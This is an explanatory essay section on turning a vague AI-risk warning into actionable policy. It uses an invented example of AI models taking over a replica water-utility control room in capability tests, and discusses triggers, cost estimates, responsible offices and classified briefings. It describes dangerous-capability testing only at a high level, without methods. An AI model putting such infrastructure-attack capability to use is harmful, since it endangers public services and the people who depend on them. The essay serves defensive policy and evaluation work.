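### Rewriting a vague warning

Suppose an AI company writes to a government, "Advanced AI could soon enable devastating attacks on essential services. Leaders must treat this as an urgent priority." A minister could agree and still do nothing. The table expands the warning one addition at a time, using invented details about a fictional water industry.

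| Addition | New text |
|---|---|
| What has changed | In January an AI model took over a replica of a water company's control room in 2 of 20 attempts. In July a newer model succeeded in 11 of 20. |
| Confidence | We are confident in these results because the government's testing institute repeated them. We know of no plan for an attack. We put the chance of one that cuts off a city's water in the next two years at 10%, and it could be anywhere from 3% to 20%. |
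| Indicator | Each month the institute will run the same test on the best models that anyone can download. |
| Trigger | If one of those models succeeds in at least a quarter of attempts, the water regulator will start the emergency measure within two weeks. |
| Measures and costs | Now, all water companies should practice running their plants by hand, at a total cost of $40 million over two years. After the trigger, they should disconnect remote access to their control rooms, which costs $3 million a week. |
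| Responsible office | The regulator's head of resilience gives both orders. If she decides against either, she explains why to the minister in writing. |

The added statements about confidence separate the model's ability from anyone's intention to use it, which the original warning did not distinguish. An official who learns that the test is reliable but that nobody has found a plot will not expect an attack next week, and may be less likely to call the warning a false alarm when none comes.

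The costs are also a reason to start the two measures at different times. Suppose an attack would cause $3 billion in damage, and staff who had practiced in exercises would halve it. If the chance of an attack were 10%, the exercises would save $150 million on average. They would still be worth their $40 million cost if the chance were at the bottom of the range.

Disconnecting remote access is harder to justify. With practiced staff, an attack would cost $1.5 billion, so preventing 80% of attacks would save an average of $1.2 billion per attempt. Disconnection costs $3 million a week, so it is worthwhile only if the chance of an attack is above 1 in 400 each week. A 10% chance over two years is only about 1 in 1,000 each week. The trigger should therefore be set at the point where experts would expect the weekly chance to be at least two and a half times what it is now.

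The test needs enough attempts to be reliable. If the institute ran only 20, a model with a true success rate of 15% would succeed in at least a quarter of them about one time in six. Running a few hundred attempts before disconnecting anything would take little effort by comparison.

The new text would not help anyone carry out an attack, because it leaves out the models' names, the flaws they exploited, the equipment and the steps they took. Readers learn that such an attack is possible, but the vague version already implied that. Officials can publish this trigger safely because attackers do not control the test. If the trigger were three break-ins in a month, officials would do better to keep the number private, because attackers could stay below it.

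### Who should be responsible?

The water example is easy because a regulator already exists, but for many AI dangers no body is clearly responsible. Mengesha and colleagues found that the British government had not named a body to work out what capabilities its departments would collectively need in an AI crisis. For the danger that AI will automate AI research, the Center for American Progress' *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* proposes a new committee of both houses of Congress. Such a committee could receive the warning and draft a law, but it could not respond to an emergency.

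A committee may not control the money either. The 9/11 Commission recommended that Congress bring the committees that authorize intelligence programs closer to those that fund them, and the House Intelligence Committee listed this as one of the most significant recommendations not yet carried out.

Naming a responsible office does not guarantee action, because the office also needs money, legal power and a measure it can carry out. The 9/11 Commission asked the Department of Homeland Security to complete, as quickly as possible, a system that records travelers' fingerprints or faces when they enter and leave the country. More than twenty years later, the House Intelligence Committee reported that the system was still incomplete, especially for people leaving, and attributed this largely to infrastructure and practical difficulties.

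### What the advice rests on

Some additions in the rewritten warning have better support than others, and no one has tested any of them with officials who received AI warnings.

| Advice | Support | Kind of support |
|---|---|---|
| State plainly what has changed | Bush read the August 2001 brief as history because it left the current danger implicit | One well-documented case |
| Separate ability from intention | Israeli officials had Hamas's plan in detail but doubted that Hamas could or would carry it out | Analogy |
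| Choose indicators in advance | Recommended by the 9/11 Commission, which found that nobody had tried it for aircraft | Analogy |
| Agree on a clear trigger | Experiments on climate cooperation, cited by Mengesha, in which people stopped cooperating when they did not know where the threshold for disaster lay | Experiments, but not with governments or AI |
| Match each measure to its cost | Calculations like the one above | Arithmetic, as reliable as its estimates |
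| Name a responsible office | Nobody had the job of completing the actions from Britain's MERS exercise, and some remained unfinished | Documented cases, with the border system as a counterexample |
| Demonstrate the danger | Officials met the banks on the day Anthropic announced Mythos | One recent case with several possible explanations |
| Avoid needless alarms | More tornado deaths where more warnings were false | Statistical evidence about the public, not officials |

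The advice to name an office and state the danger plainly is the easiest to accept, since following it has almost no downside. Triggers deserve more caution. Mengesha warns that false positives from a badly chosen trigger damage its credibility and create pressure to relax it, while false negatives let harm build up unseen.

### When officials need more detail

The rewritten warning is enough for a regulator to order exercises. She would need more to decide which equipment to replace first, because replacing all of it might take years. She would also need more before imposing a measure that was very expensive, hard to reverse or harmful to people outside the industry. She may also not believe the company.

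A confidential briefing can supply what the public version leaves out. The regulator could bring her own engineers, see records of both failed and successful attempts, and ask for a variation the company had not prepared. An independent evaluator could run that variation on an isolated system. These checks would address the company's commercial interest better than arguing about its motives. The regulator might then receive a list of the vulnerable equipment, while only the few people who needed the method to design a repair would see it.

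Secrecy can also exclude people who should be included. The House Intelligence Committee found that clearance rules still isolate specialists from one another and that agencies classify too much. It recommended sharing more at an unclassified level and passing more threat information to private industry. Its chairman already combines classified briefings for government and industry leaders with broader unclassified discussions. A classified warning about AI may reach only officials who do not understand the model, because the people who do may work for a company and lack clearances.

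Mengesha's proposed registry divides access in a similar way. Many people could read the scenarios, but the organizations involved would share their plans only with each other and the coordinating authority. Outsiders could not check whether the plans were any good, so Mengesha would have an independent panel set the standards for auditing them.

The regulator should also receive a version of the warning that she can share. Intelligence agencies have long put a less secret version of a report below a "tear line," which the recipient can share with people who lack a clearance. In the water example, that version could list which equipment plant managers should disconnect and by when, without explaining how a model would break into it. In July 2001 the immigration service's representative asked for such a summary for her field offices but never received one.
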